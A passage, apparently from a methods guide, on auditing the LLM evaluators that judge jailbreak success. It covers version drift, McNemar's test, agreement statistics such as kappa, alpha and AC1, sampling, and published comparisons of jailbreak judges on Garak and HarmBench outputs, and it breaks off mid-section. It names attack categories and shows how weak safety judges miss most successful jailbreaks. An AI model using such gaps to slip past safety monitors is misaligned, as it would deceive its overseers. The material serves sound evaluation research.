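Auditors replace an evaluator when its provider shuts it down or when a newer model seems better, but it's hard to predict what the replacement will do. Yang and colleagues tested eight evaluators along two upgrade paths: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. They compared each evaluator with the next one on its path, using four datasets with reference labels, in 18 tests altogether.

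At the usual 5% level, 18 tests would produce about one false positive on average even if no upgrade made any difference. Yang and colleagues therefore used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/18, the next below 0.05/17, and so on. Two of the 18 comparisons were significant after the correction, both for the upgrade from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. On LLMBar, the set of 419 answer pairs used for the debates, that upgrade raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. The other gain, on a sample of human preferences from Chatbot Arena, was smaller. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of their nine tests was significant even before the correction.

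The four datasets test general judgment, such as which of two answers better follows an instruction. None tests whether a model crossed a safety boundary, so a newer MiniMax model could still be better or worse at spotting jailbreaks. Versions with similar accuracy can also give different verdicts. Two versions that are each right on 850 of 1,000 transcripts could disagree on as many as 300, if they never err on the same transcript.

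In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same set of machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially built test set, but the difference on the ordinary proposals was small enough that it could have been chance. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the ordinary proposals the same score but wrote a separate, specific justification for each, so someone who read a few of its answers might not have noticed the problem.

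Some verdicts change even when the same version is rerun, so Zhang and Yang had each version score the proposals twice to separate the effect of the upgrade from this noise. They then looked at which proposals fell into the top 30%. Changing the version altered more of that selection than rerunning the same version did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Hosted models don't change in a consistent direction across updates either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates in essay scoring, and none passed its test for equivalence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4 on a standard measure of agreement, but Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Sonnet 4.5. Like Zhang and Yang's evidence, this comes from outside safety, but it gives an auditor no reason to assume a newer evaluator will be stricter or more accurate.

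### Rescoring the old transcripts

When an auditor rescores stored transcripts with another evaluator version, any difference in the verdicts comes from the evaluator, apart from its ordinary flips.

Suppose an auditor has 500 transcripts from last year's model. Version 1 of her evaluator flagged 30 of them, or 6%, as escapes. She runs version 2 on the same transcripts, and it flags 45, or 9%. Then she compares the two verdicts for each transcript.

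| | Version 2: escape | Version 2: no escape |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1: escape** | 25 | 5 |
| **Version 1: no escape** | 20 | 450 |

McNemar's test uses only the 25 transcripts on which the versions differ, because the 475 on which they agree can't show that one is stricter than the other. If neither were stricter overall, each would be equally likely to give the stricter verdict on any of the 25. The observed split is 20 to 5. Under that assumption, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would have a probability of about 0.004, so chance is a poor explanation. The estimated difference is 15 of 500, or 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 5.

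An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 30 of 500 with 45 of 500, as if they came from two separate sets of transcripts, would get a p-value of about 0.07 and might conclude that the versions didn't differ.

If version 2 had added 20 flags and dropped 20, McNemar's test would find no difference, although 40 verdicts had changed. The changes might not matter for the escape rate, but they would matter to anyone studying which attacks work. The auditor should therefore report both the 20 flags added and the 5 dropped, along with the p-value. The test also assumes that the transcripts are independent. If 15 of the 20 new flags come from one attack template, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 15, and she should compare groups of related transcripts instead of individual ones.

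The test can't show which version is right, so people have to read the 25 transcripts on which the versions disagree, preferably without knowing which version gave which verdict. Suppose they find that 18 of the 20 new flags are true escapes, and that 4 of the 5 dropped flags were too. Version 2 was then right on 19 of the 25 (18 new flags and one correctly dropped) and version 1 on 6. The two versions gave the same verdict on each of the other 475 transcripts, so version 2 makes 13 fewer mistakes overall. The auditor has learned this from 25 human readings instead of 500, though she still doesn't know how many mistakes the two versions share.

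### Splitting a change between model and evaluator

This year the developer releases a new model. The auditor collects 500 new transcripts and scores them with version 2, which flags 50, or 10%. Last year's report listed 6%. A reader who compares the two reports will think the escape rate rose by 4 percentage points.

But the old model scores 9% under version 2, so the change of evaluator accounts for 3 of the 4 points and the change of model for 1. If the two sets of transcripts are independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference between 45 and 50 escapes runs from about −2.6 to +4.6 points, so the auditor has no good evidence that the new model is easier to break.

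She got this split by rescoring the old model's transcripts. Running version 1 on the new model's transcripts instead might have given a different split.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 6% | 9% |
| **New model** | ? | 10% |

If the missing figure is 7%, the two routes agree, because version 2 adds 3 points for either model and the new model is 1 point higher under either version. If it is 5%, they conflict. On the new model's transcripts, the change of evaluator accounts for 5 points and the change of model for −1. The new model then looks slightly worse than the old one under version 2 and slightly better under version 1.

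The split is independent of the route only if changing the evaluator version moves both models' rates by the same amount. There are two common reasons it might not. First, the models may fail in different styles. If version 2 is better at recognising an ending given away through hints, and the new model hints more often, the upgrade will raise the new model's rate more. Second, the models may have different true escape rates. Suppose version 1 catches 60% of true escapes, version 2 catches 90%, and neither raises false alarms. The upgrade then adds 3 points to the measured rate of a model with a true rate of 10%, but only 0.6 points for a model with a true rate of 2%.

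A conflict between the routes can change which model ranks higher. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, found an example in a language task unrelated to safety, extracting relationships between entities from documents. They kept the stored predictions of two methods and replaced only the reference labels with a later, corrected set. This reversed the order of the two methods on one measure, although the new difference was small enough to count as a tie.

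The auditor should fill in all four cells if she can, which takes one extra run of the old evaluator. If the routes disagree, she should publish the table rather than a single split. If the provider has already withdrawn version 1, the missing cell stays empty. She can still compare the models under version 2, at 9% and 10%, but can't find out whether version 1 would have ranked them the same way.

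### When nobody announces the change

Rescoring works when the auditor knows that the evaluator has changed, but a hosted evaluator may change without notice while scoring a product every day. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to detect this. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of items, called anchors. The current evaluator then rescores an anchor at regular intervals between new items, and software tracks the gap between its scores and the human labels. The anchors stay the same, so changes in the product can't affect this gap, and any shift in it means the evaluator has changed. If the product's scores and the anchors both trigger an alarm within a set window, the method attributes the change to the evaluator, since the product's scores also depend on it.

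Li tried this on datasets of general answer quality and of summaries. On the answer-quality data, the monitor detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs, and after a switch to stricter instructions it identified the right cause in 110 of 120. Li also tested a common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test at the 5% level each time a new score arrives. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each repeated test adds another chance of error. An auditor who checks her anchors daily needs a test designed for repeated checks, like Li's, or a much stricter threshold.

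The anchors also have to resemble the transcripts scored in the audit. Zhang and Yang found that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on their anchors but by 0.73 on the wider pool. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the change. A set of textbook jailbreaks might therefore show that an evaluator has changed but give a poor estimate of how much an audit's escape rate will change.

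### Does pinning keep a worse evaluator in use?

Pinning means keeping one fixed evaluator version so that results remain comparable, but it also preserves that version's mistakes. An evaluator that catches 60% of escapes and raises no false alarms will report a rate of about 6% when the true rate is 10%, and it will still do so next year. It may also catch a smaller share of escapes if attackers find methods it recognises poorly.

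The objection is right about accuracy, but it assumes that the replacement is better. Qwen3-4B was better than Qwen3-1.7B, but Mistral-Small 3.2 was much worse than the version it replaced at judging research proposals. When Zhang and Yang tried the same Mistral upgrade on code reviews, it could still tell good from bad, so even a bad result in one field may not hold in another. An auditor therefore has to test the replacement on her own kind of transcript.

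Zhang and Yang suggest doing this with about 200 evaluator calls before the new version scores anything important. If the new version gives most items the same score or barely separates good items from bad ones, the auditor shouldn't use it. If it reorders items more than a rerun of the same version would, she should rescore the old material or keep the old version. If scores have only shifted up or down overall, she can adjust for the shift. The thresholds are provisional, because Zhang and Yang settled them after seeing some of their data, and later tests on two pairs of hosted models checked only part of the procedure. For an evaluator that returns only "escape" or "no escape", the nearest equivalent of the first failure is giving almost every transcript the same verdict, including those that people have labelled as escapes.

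A reasonable policy is to use one evaluator version throughout each comparison and upgrade between comparisons. At each upgrade, both versions should score the same transcripts, which has to happen before the provider shuts down the old one. If human readers confirm that version 2 found real escapes that version 1 missed, the auditor should publish the revised 9% for last year's model next to the original 6%, and label each with its evaluator version. Keeping only the 6% would leave a known underestimate on record, and replacing it without comment would make it look as if last year's model had changed.

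## Measuring how often evaluators disagree

The two-by-two table used to compare two versions of one evaluator can also compare any two evaluators, such as a phrase list and a prompted language model, or a model and a person. Suppose evaluators A and B score the same 1,000 transcripts. A flags 30 as escapes and B flags 25, but only 10 are flagged by both.

| | B: escape | B: no escape |
|---|---|---|
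| **A: escape** | 10 | 20 |
| **A: no escape** | 15 | 955 |

A and B flagged 45 different transcripts between them and agreed on only 10 of those, so the choice of evaluator matters more than a reader might conclude from the two similar escape rates, 3.0% and 2.5%.

### The disagreement rate

The disagreement rate D is the share of transcripts on which two evaluators give different verdicts:

D = (A only + B only) / N = (20 + 15) / 1,000 = 3.5%

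Erez and colleagues use this definition and calculate D separately for each combination of tested model and attack category, because an overall figure can average together a category where the evaluators nearly always agree and one where they rarely do.

With more than two evaluators, D is calculated for each pair and the results are averaged. Suppose evaluator C joins the audit, and D is 3.5% for A and B, 9.0% for A and C, and 9.5% for B and C. The average is 7.3%. C disagrees with both A and B on 75 of the 110 transcripts that split the panel, which the average doesn't show, so the auditor should also publish the figure for each pair. She should state that the 7.3% is an average over pairs. With three evaluators and two possible verdicts, that average is always two-thirds of the share of transcripts on which the panel is split, here 11.0%.

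The rule for answers without a verdict affects D as well as the escape rate. If B gave no verdict on 10 of the 20 transcripts that only A flagged, D is 2.5% when the auditor drops those 10 and 3.5% when she counts them as "no escape". *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) surveyed 24 papers and found that they almost never presented their handling of such answers as a deliberate choice.

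Part of D is ordinary flipping. If A calls a transcript an escape with probability p and B does so with probability q, independent readings differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Some algebra turns this into a useful form. Averaged over all transcripts,

D = average of the two flip rates + average of (p − q)²

If A's flip rate is 1.0% and B's is 1.4%, flips account for 1.2 of the 3.5 points. The other 2.3 come from real differences between the evaluators.

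*Thumb on the scale* shows how much this can matter. In its experiment, AI adjudicators ruled on 378 player actions in a wargame, with the die rolls held fixed. When the adjudicators set the difficulty of each action themselves, replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 17.5% of the outcomes. When they started from a rulebook's difficulty, the same replacement changed 7.7%. It looks as if the two models differ far more when left to their own judgement. But simply rerunning the same model changed 14.7% and 4.4% of outcomes on average, which leaves 2.8 and 3.3 points for the difference between models. (Opus ran in different software for its reruns, so these subtractions are approximate.)

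### How far apart the escape rates can be

A's escape rate is the both-flag share plus the A-only share, and B's is the both-flag share plus the B-only share. The shared part cancels when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other:

Gap between the rates = |A only − B only| / N

D is the sum of the same two numbers, so the gap, which is their difference, can never exceed D. In the example, the gap is 0.5 points and D is 3.5 points. A small D therefore means that swapping one evaluator for the other would barely have changed the escape rate on these transcripts.

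Two evaluators can report the same rate and still disagree about individual transcripts. If A and B each flagged 30 transcripts and had none in common, both would report 3.0%, but D would be 6.0%. In the wargame experiment, a panel of four models changed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rulebook had produced. The number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, because 24 changes added a success and 16 removed one.

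D also can't exceed the sum of the two escape rates. With rates of 3.0% and 2.5%, D is at most 5.5%, even if the evaluators never flag the same transcript. A fixed threshold for D is therefore a poor test when escapes are rare. Erez and colleagues examined any attack category where D was above 5%, which worked for them because most of their categories were far above it. An auditor who applied their threshold to A and B would not have investigated further.

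### Kappa and alpha

Raw agreement, 1 − D, is 96.5% in the example. That sounds high, but two evaluators that each flag a few transcripts at random will also agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from the two escape rates. If A and B flagged independently, both would flag 0.03 × 0.025 = 0.075% of transcripts, and neither would flag 0.97 × 0.975 = 94.575%. Chance agreement is therefore 94.65%, and kappa is (0.965 − 0.9465) / (1 − 0.9465), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A and B share 10 flags, well above the average of less than one expected by chance.

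Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D / (disagreement expected by chance)

Here chance means drawing two verdicts at random from the pooled set of 2,000, of which 55 are "escape". Two verdicts drawn this way differ 5.35% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 3.5/5.35, which is also about 0.35. Alpha can handle more than two evaluators, missing verdicts and graded scores, while Cohen's kappa in its basic form compares two evaluators at a time. For several evaluators that all return yes-or-no verdicts, auditors often use Fleiss' kappa instead. Rao and Callison-Burch show that alpha exceeds Fleiss' kappa by exactly (1 − κ)/(number of verdicts), which is negligible in most audits, so publishing both adds little. The Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations between two evaluators' yes-or-no verdicts are always equal (also about 0.35 here), so publishing more than one of them adds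 nothing.

Correcting for chance can greatly reduce measured agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, raw agreement with the reference labels exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 evaluators on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions. An evaluator with 85% agreement there had a kappa of about 0.48.

Both coefficients depend heavily on how common escapes are. Suppose A and B again disagree on 35 of 1,000 transcripts, but the model is so weak that both evaluators flag 485 and neither flags 480. D is still 3.5%, but kappa is now 0.93. Statisticians call the low value in the first case the kappa paradox, which Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. An auditor therefore can't attribute a difference in kappa between a weak model and a well-defended one to the evaluators alone.

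Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of similar agreement rates producing very different alphas in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They asked six models to evaluate answers in English and five other languages, and checked whether each model's verdict changed with the language. One question was whether an answer to a request for professional advice was a refusal, and almost none were. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching verdicts 99.88% of the time and had an alpha of 0.86, while Command-A matched 99.89% of the time and had an alpha of 0.00. When nearly every verdict is "no", alpha depends on whether the few "yes" verdicts match across languages. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict every time, so its alpha was undefined because the formula divides by the expected disagreement, which was zero.

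Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reading raw and chance-corrected agreement together. It also helps to have a baseline for how well human raters agree with each other. *EJAI* (2026) checked whether an AI system's claims were faithful to its sources. The average kappa between GPT-4o and a human rater was only 0.20, but the human raters reached 0.34 with each other, so the low agreement was partly due to the task or the mix of labels.

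### AC1 and positive agreement

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid the paradox. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

AC1 = (observed agreement − 2q(1 − q)) / (1 − 2q(1 − q))

Here q is the average of the two escape rates, 2.75% in the example. Gwet assumes that evaluators guess only on hard cases. He estimates the share of guesses as 4q(1 − q), which is largest when the two verdicts are equally common. A guess matches the other evaluator's verdict half the time, so chance agreement is 5.3% instead of kappa's 94.65%, and AC1 is about 0.96.

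AC1 stays high when nearly all verdicts are "no escape". This suits an auditor who cares equally about both kinds of verdict, but can badly mislead one who cares mainly about escapes. If none of A's flags had matched B's, AC1 would still have been 0.94.

Positive agreement leaves out the transcripts that neither evaluator flagged:

Positive agreement = 2 × both / (A's flags + B's flags) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

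Positive agreement measures how often, when one evaluator flags a transcript, the other flags it too. B also flags 10 of the 30 transcripts that A flags, and A also flags 10 of the 25 that B flags. Positive agreement is the average of these two rates, weighted by each evaluator's number of flags. It has the same formula as the F1 score, which machine-learning papers use to compare a classifier with reference labels.

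Positive agreement does not correct for chance, so it misleads when escapes are common. Two evaluators that each flag 80% of transcripts at random would have a positive agreement of 0.80. When escapes are rare, evaluators seldom flag the same transcript by chance, so the problem mostly disappears and kappa is close to positive agreement. In the example, kappa is 0.35 and positive agreement is 0.36. The low kappa reflects how few flags the evaluators share, and is not a statistical artefact.

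The table compares the example with two others. In one, a script that always answers "no escape" replaces B. In the other, A and B disagree on 35 transcripts, but escapes make up about half of the set.

| | A and B | A and the script | Escapes in about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disagreement rate** | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| **Krippendorff's alpha** | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.93 |
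| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| **Positive agreement** | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The script agrees with A slightly better than B does, as measured by the disagreement rate and AC1, although it never reads a transcript. Most of the 1,000 transcripts are easy refusals, and agreement on those dominates both measures. An auditor could halve D to 1.75% and raise AC1 to 0.98 by adding another 1,000 harmless requests that both evaluators cleared, but kappa and positive agreement would barely change.

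Some researchers draw the opposite lesson from the paradox and drop kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, AC1 and an adjusted kappa called PABAK because its validation sets are deliberately skewed towards one label. That is reasonable unless the study is about the rare label, as an escape audit is. For yes-or-no verdicts, PABAK also equals 1 − 2D, where D is the disagreement rate, so it adds no information to D.

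### Which figures to report

The auditor should publish the four counts in the two-by-two table, since a reader can calculate every coefficient from them. She should also report D, which limits how far the escape rate could move, and positive agreement, which shows whether the evaluators find the same escapes. Kappa or alpha is worth adding if readers will compare the audit with others that report it, as long as the escape rates appear next to it.

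The counts also show whether one evaluator is stricter than the other, which the coefficients do not capture. Suppose A flags 45 transcripts and B flags 10, all of which are among A's 45. D is still 3.5%, and alpha, AC1 and positive agreement are unchanged. But the escape rates are now 4.5% and 1.0%, and all the disagreement comes from B being stricter about what counts as an escape. The auditor might fix that by clarifying the criterion or moving a threshold. In the original example, A and B are about equally strict but flag different transcripts, so no change of threshold would make their lists match.

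### What the both-flag and either-flag rates bound

In the original example, both evaluators flag the same 1.0% of the transcripts, and at least one flags 4.5%. The true escape rate could still be lower than 1.0% or higher than 4.5%.

If people review only the 35 disputed transcripts, the auditor will get a rate between 1.0%, if they reject every flag, and 4.5%, if they confirm every flag. The true rate has to lie in that range only if the evaluators are never both wrong about the same transcript. If the 10 shared flags were all false alarms, the true rate could be zero. If 19 of the 955 transcripts that both evaluators cleared contained escapes, it could be as high as 6.4%.

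Shared mistakes are a concern because language models often agree with each other more than with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured both kinds of agreement on graded rubric items, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. In one condition, four evaluators averaged 0.70 with each other and 0.46 with the reference labels, and they also agreed more with each other in every other condition it reports. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting the rubric more clearly made five evaluators agree more with each other but not more with people. In *Thumb on the scale*, eight AI systems gave the same answer to a question about Australian clinical policy, and an AI checking the answer key sided with them, but the policy document showed that they were all wrong.

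The only way to find escapes that both evaluators missed is to read some of the transcripts that neither flagged. Even if a person reads a random 200 of these 955 transcripts and finds no escapes, the 955 could still contain as many as 12, which is more than the 10 that both evaluators caught.

### Choosing which transcripts to compare

If both evaluators are cheap to run, the auditor can use them to score every item. Often, though, B is a person or an expensive model and can score only a sample.

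A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of D, but it contains few transcripts that at least one evaluator flagged. In 200 random transcripts from the example, she should expect about seven disagreements and only two shared flags, far too few to estimate positive agreement.

She can do better by using A's verdicts, which she already has. Suppose B scores all 30 transcripts that A flagged, along with 200 chosen at random from the 970 that A cleared. B rejects 20 of the 30 flags and flags 3 of the 200. That makes 23 disagreements in 230 transcripts, or 10%, but this figure is far too high for the whole audit because flagged transcripts make up a much larger share of the sample than of the audit.

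To correct it, she weights each transcript by the number it represents. The 30 flagged transcripts represent only themselves. Each of the 200 others represents 970/200 = 4.85 transcripts, so the 3 new flags stand for about 14.6:

D ≈ (20 + 14.6) / 1,000 ≈ 3.5%

Positive agreement should be calculated with the same weights, which give 20 / (30 + 24.6), or about 0.37. The unweighted sample would give 20 / (30 + 13), or about 0.47, which is too high because the sample undercounts the escapes that only B finds.

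The estimate is uncertain because it relies on three transcripts. A 95% interval for 3 in 200 runs from 0.3% to 4.3%, which puts D between about 2.3% and 6.2%. Reading more of the transcripts that A cleared would narrow the interval. The reweighting also works only if every transcript had a known chance of selection, so an auditor can use a colleague's folder of "interesting disagreements" to study why the evaluators differ, but not to estimate D.

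### How certain the figures are

If the auditor cares only about these 1,000 transcripts and both evaluators scored all of them, there is no sampling error in D, although a rerun might still flip some verdicts. Usually she wants to know how often A and B would disagree on other attempts of the same kind. The simplest 95% interval is

D ± 1.96 × √(D(1 − D)/N)

which gives 2.4% to 4.6%. Wilson's interval, available in most statistics packages, is safer for small counts because it never goes below zero. Here it runs from 2.5% to 4.8%.

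Positive agreement is much less certain, with an interval from about 0.22 to 0.53, because only 45 transcripts contribute to it. Kappa is also uncertain when one label is rare. On one measure in *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about scientific computing, an evaluator agreed with people in 83.8% of 80 cases, but its kappa was 0.20, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.46. This result is consistent with both chance agreement and a moderately useful evaluator.

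Like McNemar's test, these formulas assume independent attempts, and repeated prompts or a shared attack template break that assumption. Suppose the 1,000 transcripts come from 100 prompts with ten attempts each, and disagreements within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The sample then carries about as much information as 270 independent transcripts (1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)), and the interval for D widens to roughly 1.9% to 6.4%.

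The auditor doesn't have to know the correlation. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups. The software draws 100 prompts at random from the 100, allowing repeats, keeps all ten attempts for each, and calculates D. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the D values form the interval. If many prompts share a template, the template should be the group.

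The bootstrap is unreliable with few groups. *Thumb on the scale* had nine groups, one for each game. For the rulebook-based adjudicators, the bootstrap gave a range of 0.5 to 6.1 points for the extra disagreement from changing models, which excludes zero. A stricter method that leaves out one game at a time gave −0.2 to 6.8, which includes zero. An audit with nine attack templates has the same problem, however many transcripts each template produces.

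### Variance shares

Another approach estimates how much of the variation in verdicts comes from each source. It comes from generalisability theory, which researchers in psychological and educational testing developed to separate differences between students from differences between examiners. In an audit, the same method separates differences between transcripts from differences between evaluators.

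With verdicts recorded as 1 or 0, a standard analysis of variance for A and B attributes about 35% of the variance to the transcripts and none to either evaluator being stricter overall. The remaining 65% comes from disagreements over particular transcripts and from ordinary flips. The transcripts' share is close to alpha because both measure how much a verdict depends on the transcript rather than on which evaluator reads it.

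The choice of evaluator can matter even when the evaluators' share is small. In the case where A flagged 45 transcripts and B flagged 10, the evaluators' share is only about 2%, although one escape rate is 4.5 times the other. When nearly all verdicts are 0, even a large relative difference in strictness produces only a small share.

*Thumb on the scale* applied this method to its wargame rulings, using each action's chance of success under the adjudicator's ruling as the outcome.

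| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| **The player's action** | 34.0% |
| **Adjudication method (free or rulebook-based)** | 0.2% |
| **Model acting as adjudicator** | 1.0% |
| **Interaction of method and model** | 5.6% |
| **Remainder** | 59.2% |

Replacing one model with the other changed between 8% and 18% of the outcomes, before any allowance for flips, although the 1.0% share suggests that the models are interchangeable. The share is small because it describes average generosity, and the models were about equally generous overall but to different actions. A second analysis compared two software set-ups for Opus and put the interaction between set-up and method at 0.0%, yet changing the set-up altered 5.0% of outcomes under one method and 14.6% under the other. Those changes may have been mostly flips, but the paper warns that shares based on averages can hide an interaction. Auditors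 should therefore publish D next to any variance shares.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at UK AISI (2025) propose a more flexible version in *Skewed Score*. They fit a statistical model in which a score depends on the evaluator, the item, the model that wrote the answer and combinations of these. For yes-or-no verdicts, such a model uses the odds of an "escape" verdict, so it doesn't understate differences between rare rates. In the example of 45 flags against 10, A's odds of flagging a transcript are 4.7 times B's, which the statistical model would show as a large difference in strictness.

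The model can also show why alpha is low. In one example, several human and AI evaluators score answers from 1 to 10, and alpha is below zero. Dubois and colleagues estimate how strict each evaluator is, remove that difference and recalculate alpha from simulated scores. Alpha rises substantially, so most of the disagreement came from people giving consistently higher scores. The simulations also give an interval for alpha. All the data in the paper are artificial, so the paper demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how often real evaluators disagree for this reason.

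Neither approach can separate real disagreement over a particular transcript from flips unless at least some of the evaluators make a second pass.

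## How far evaluators disagree in published jailbreak tests

Several research teams have rescored stored answers from jailbreak tests with one or more extra evaluators, which shows how much an escape rate depends on the evaluator alone. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), four evaluators scored the same 596 answers, and their escape rates ranged from about 3% to 53%. In other tests, the rates differed by only a few percentage points. Some of the studies also show whether a new evaluator changes which attack or model looks worst, which can matter more to a reader than the rate.

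### Built-in rules against a prompted model

Erez and colleagues ran 25 of Garak's attack categories against Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini. They scanned each model three times, with up to 100 prompts per category, and report about 23,000 responses in total, but their appendix gives a maximum of 1,800 per scan, or about 16,000 over the nine scans. Garak's built-in evaluators scored every response, and so did Grok-4.1, using one general set of instructions.

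The disagreement rate D was above 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and above 50% in six. It ranged from 1.3% in the "Continuation" category to 97% in the "Misleading" category.

A D of 97% means the two evaluators are systematically opposed. Erez and colleagues describe a D above 50% as near-random consistency, but two evaluators whose verdicts were fair coin tosses would disagree only half the time. For D to reach 97%, either one evaluator almost always returns "escape" and the other almost never does, or they apply opposite standards. If one reports an escape rate of 5%, the other must report between 92% and 98%. The built-in evaluator for "Misleading" was right on 2.0% of responses, as judged by a third model, so reversing all its verdicts would have made it right on 98%. An auditor who finds a D like this should check for a reversed label or an inverted definition of success before reading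 any transcripts.

Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier. It labelled the responses in the 22 unstable categories without access to the other verdicts. The built-in evaluators matched its labels 72% of the time, compared with 89% for Grok-4.1, 85% for GPT-4o and 82% for Phi-4. A majority vote of these three prompted models matched 88% of the time, slightly below Grok-4.1 alone.

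These averages hide large differences between categories.

| Attack category | Built-in evaluator | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleading** | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| **MalwareGen** | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| **Topic** | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| **TAP** | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| **Leak Replay** | 88.0% | 79.0% |

The built-in evaluator did better than Grok in four of the 22 categories, so accuracy was highest when some built-in evaluators were kept. The first few replacements raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9%, at an extra cost of 15 cents per scan. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements and fell to 89.3% after all 22. In the "Topic" category, no evaluator matched the verifier more than 62.5% of the time. Erez and colleagues suggest that when all evaluators score low in a category, its success criterion may be ambiguous.

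All of these accuracy figures depend on the verifier. To check it, the first author labelled 200 responses, and the verifier agreed with 93% of the labels, with ten false alarms and four misses. Overall agreement was high, but 200 responses across 25 categories is only about eight per category, too few to establish the verifier's accuracy in any one of them. No second person labelled the responses, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed. The verifier and Grok are both language models and may make some of the same mistakes, which would inflate Grok's measured accuracy. The team calculated accuracy only in categories where the evaluators had disagreed, so 72% probably understates the built-in evaluators' accuracy across the whole scan.

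### What "±33%" means

Erez and colleagues also state that escape rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the evaluator. For each category, they took the share of responses on which Grok and the verifier disagreed, then added it to Grok's escape rate and subtracted it. The two evaluators' escape rates can't differ by more than that share, so the resulting range is a bound on how far the rate could move if the verifier replaced Grok, although it looks like a confidence interval.

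The verifier's escape rate can differ from Grok's by at most the share of responses on which they disagree, and it differs by that much only if every disagreement goes the same way. Suppose Grok flags 40 of 100 responses as escapes and the verifier disagrees with it on 33. The verifier's escape rate must then lie between 7% and 73%. If the verifier rejects 18 of Grok's flags and adds 15 of its own, its rate is 37%, three points below Grok's.

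Unlike a confidence interval, this interval has no probability attached, and scanning 10,000 more responses wouldn't narrow it if the two models kept disagreeing at the same rate. The maximum may also be more than 33 points, because Grok matched the verifier on 59.5% of the "Topic" responses, which gives ±40 points by the same method.

### Four escape rates for the same 596 answers

Gao tested four evaluators on 596 answers that the developers of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, had collected from many models and attacks. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao used the majority label as the reference. The evaluators were HarmBench's own trained classifier and three small open-weight models, all prompted with the same short instructions.

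Gao reports precision and sensitivity but no escape rates. The rates follow from simple arithmetic. The number of true escapes an evaluator catches equals its sensitivity times all the true escapes, and also its precision times all its flags. Therefore

Evaluator's escape rate = human escape rate × sensitivity / precision

Gao's accuracy figures imply that people labelled about 270 of the 596 answers as escapes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these numbers and do not appear in the paper.

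| | Precision | Sensitivity | Flags (calculated) | Escape rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human majority** | – | – | 270 | 45% |
| **HarmBench classifier** | 83.5% | 97.4% | 315 | 53% |
| **Phi-3.5-mini** | 81.0% | 64.8% | 216 | 36% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 94.0% | 17.4% | 50 | 8% |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 88.9% | 5.9% | 18 | 3% |

Qwen2.5-3B missed roughly 250 escapes, so a team that used it as its evaluator could have reported that these attacks almost never work. Its precision of 88.9% would have looked reassuring, because nearly every answer it flagged was an escape. An auditor who read only the flagged answers would never find the missed escapes.

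The classifier misjudged 59 answers and Phi misjudged 136, but their overall jailbreak rates are off by similar amounts. The classifier's rate is 8 points too high and Phi's is 9 points too low. Phi's rate isn't further off because its 41 false alarms partly offset the 95 successful jailbreaks it missed.

The spread is probably wider than an auditor would see with stronger evaluators. Gao ran the models in compressed form on a single graphics processor, showed them only the first 512 tokens of each answer, and didn't tune the instructions. These choices may partly explain the low sensitivity. The classifier may also have had an advantage, since HarmBench's developers built this set of answers to validate the classifier. Gao also found that the framing around an answer can change an evaluator's verdict even when the harmful content stays the same.

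### Different instructions for the same model

Gao kept the instructions fixed and changed the model. Mu did roughly the opposite in September 2026, comparing six published evaluators. Five ran on the same model, a version of Qwen3.8-27B modified to refuse less, so differences among them come mainly from their instructions and scoring steps. The sixth, HarmBench's classifier, ran on its own weights.

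The evaluators scored two sets of human-labelled answers. The first contains 400 answers, including refusals, from four models under five attacks. The second contains the 330 answers used earlier to illustrate an evaluator's error counts. These all come from GPT-4o mini, and none is a refusal.

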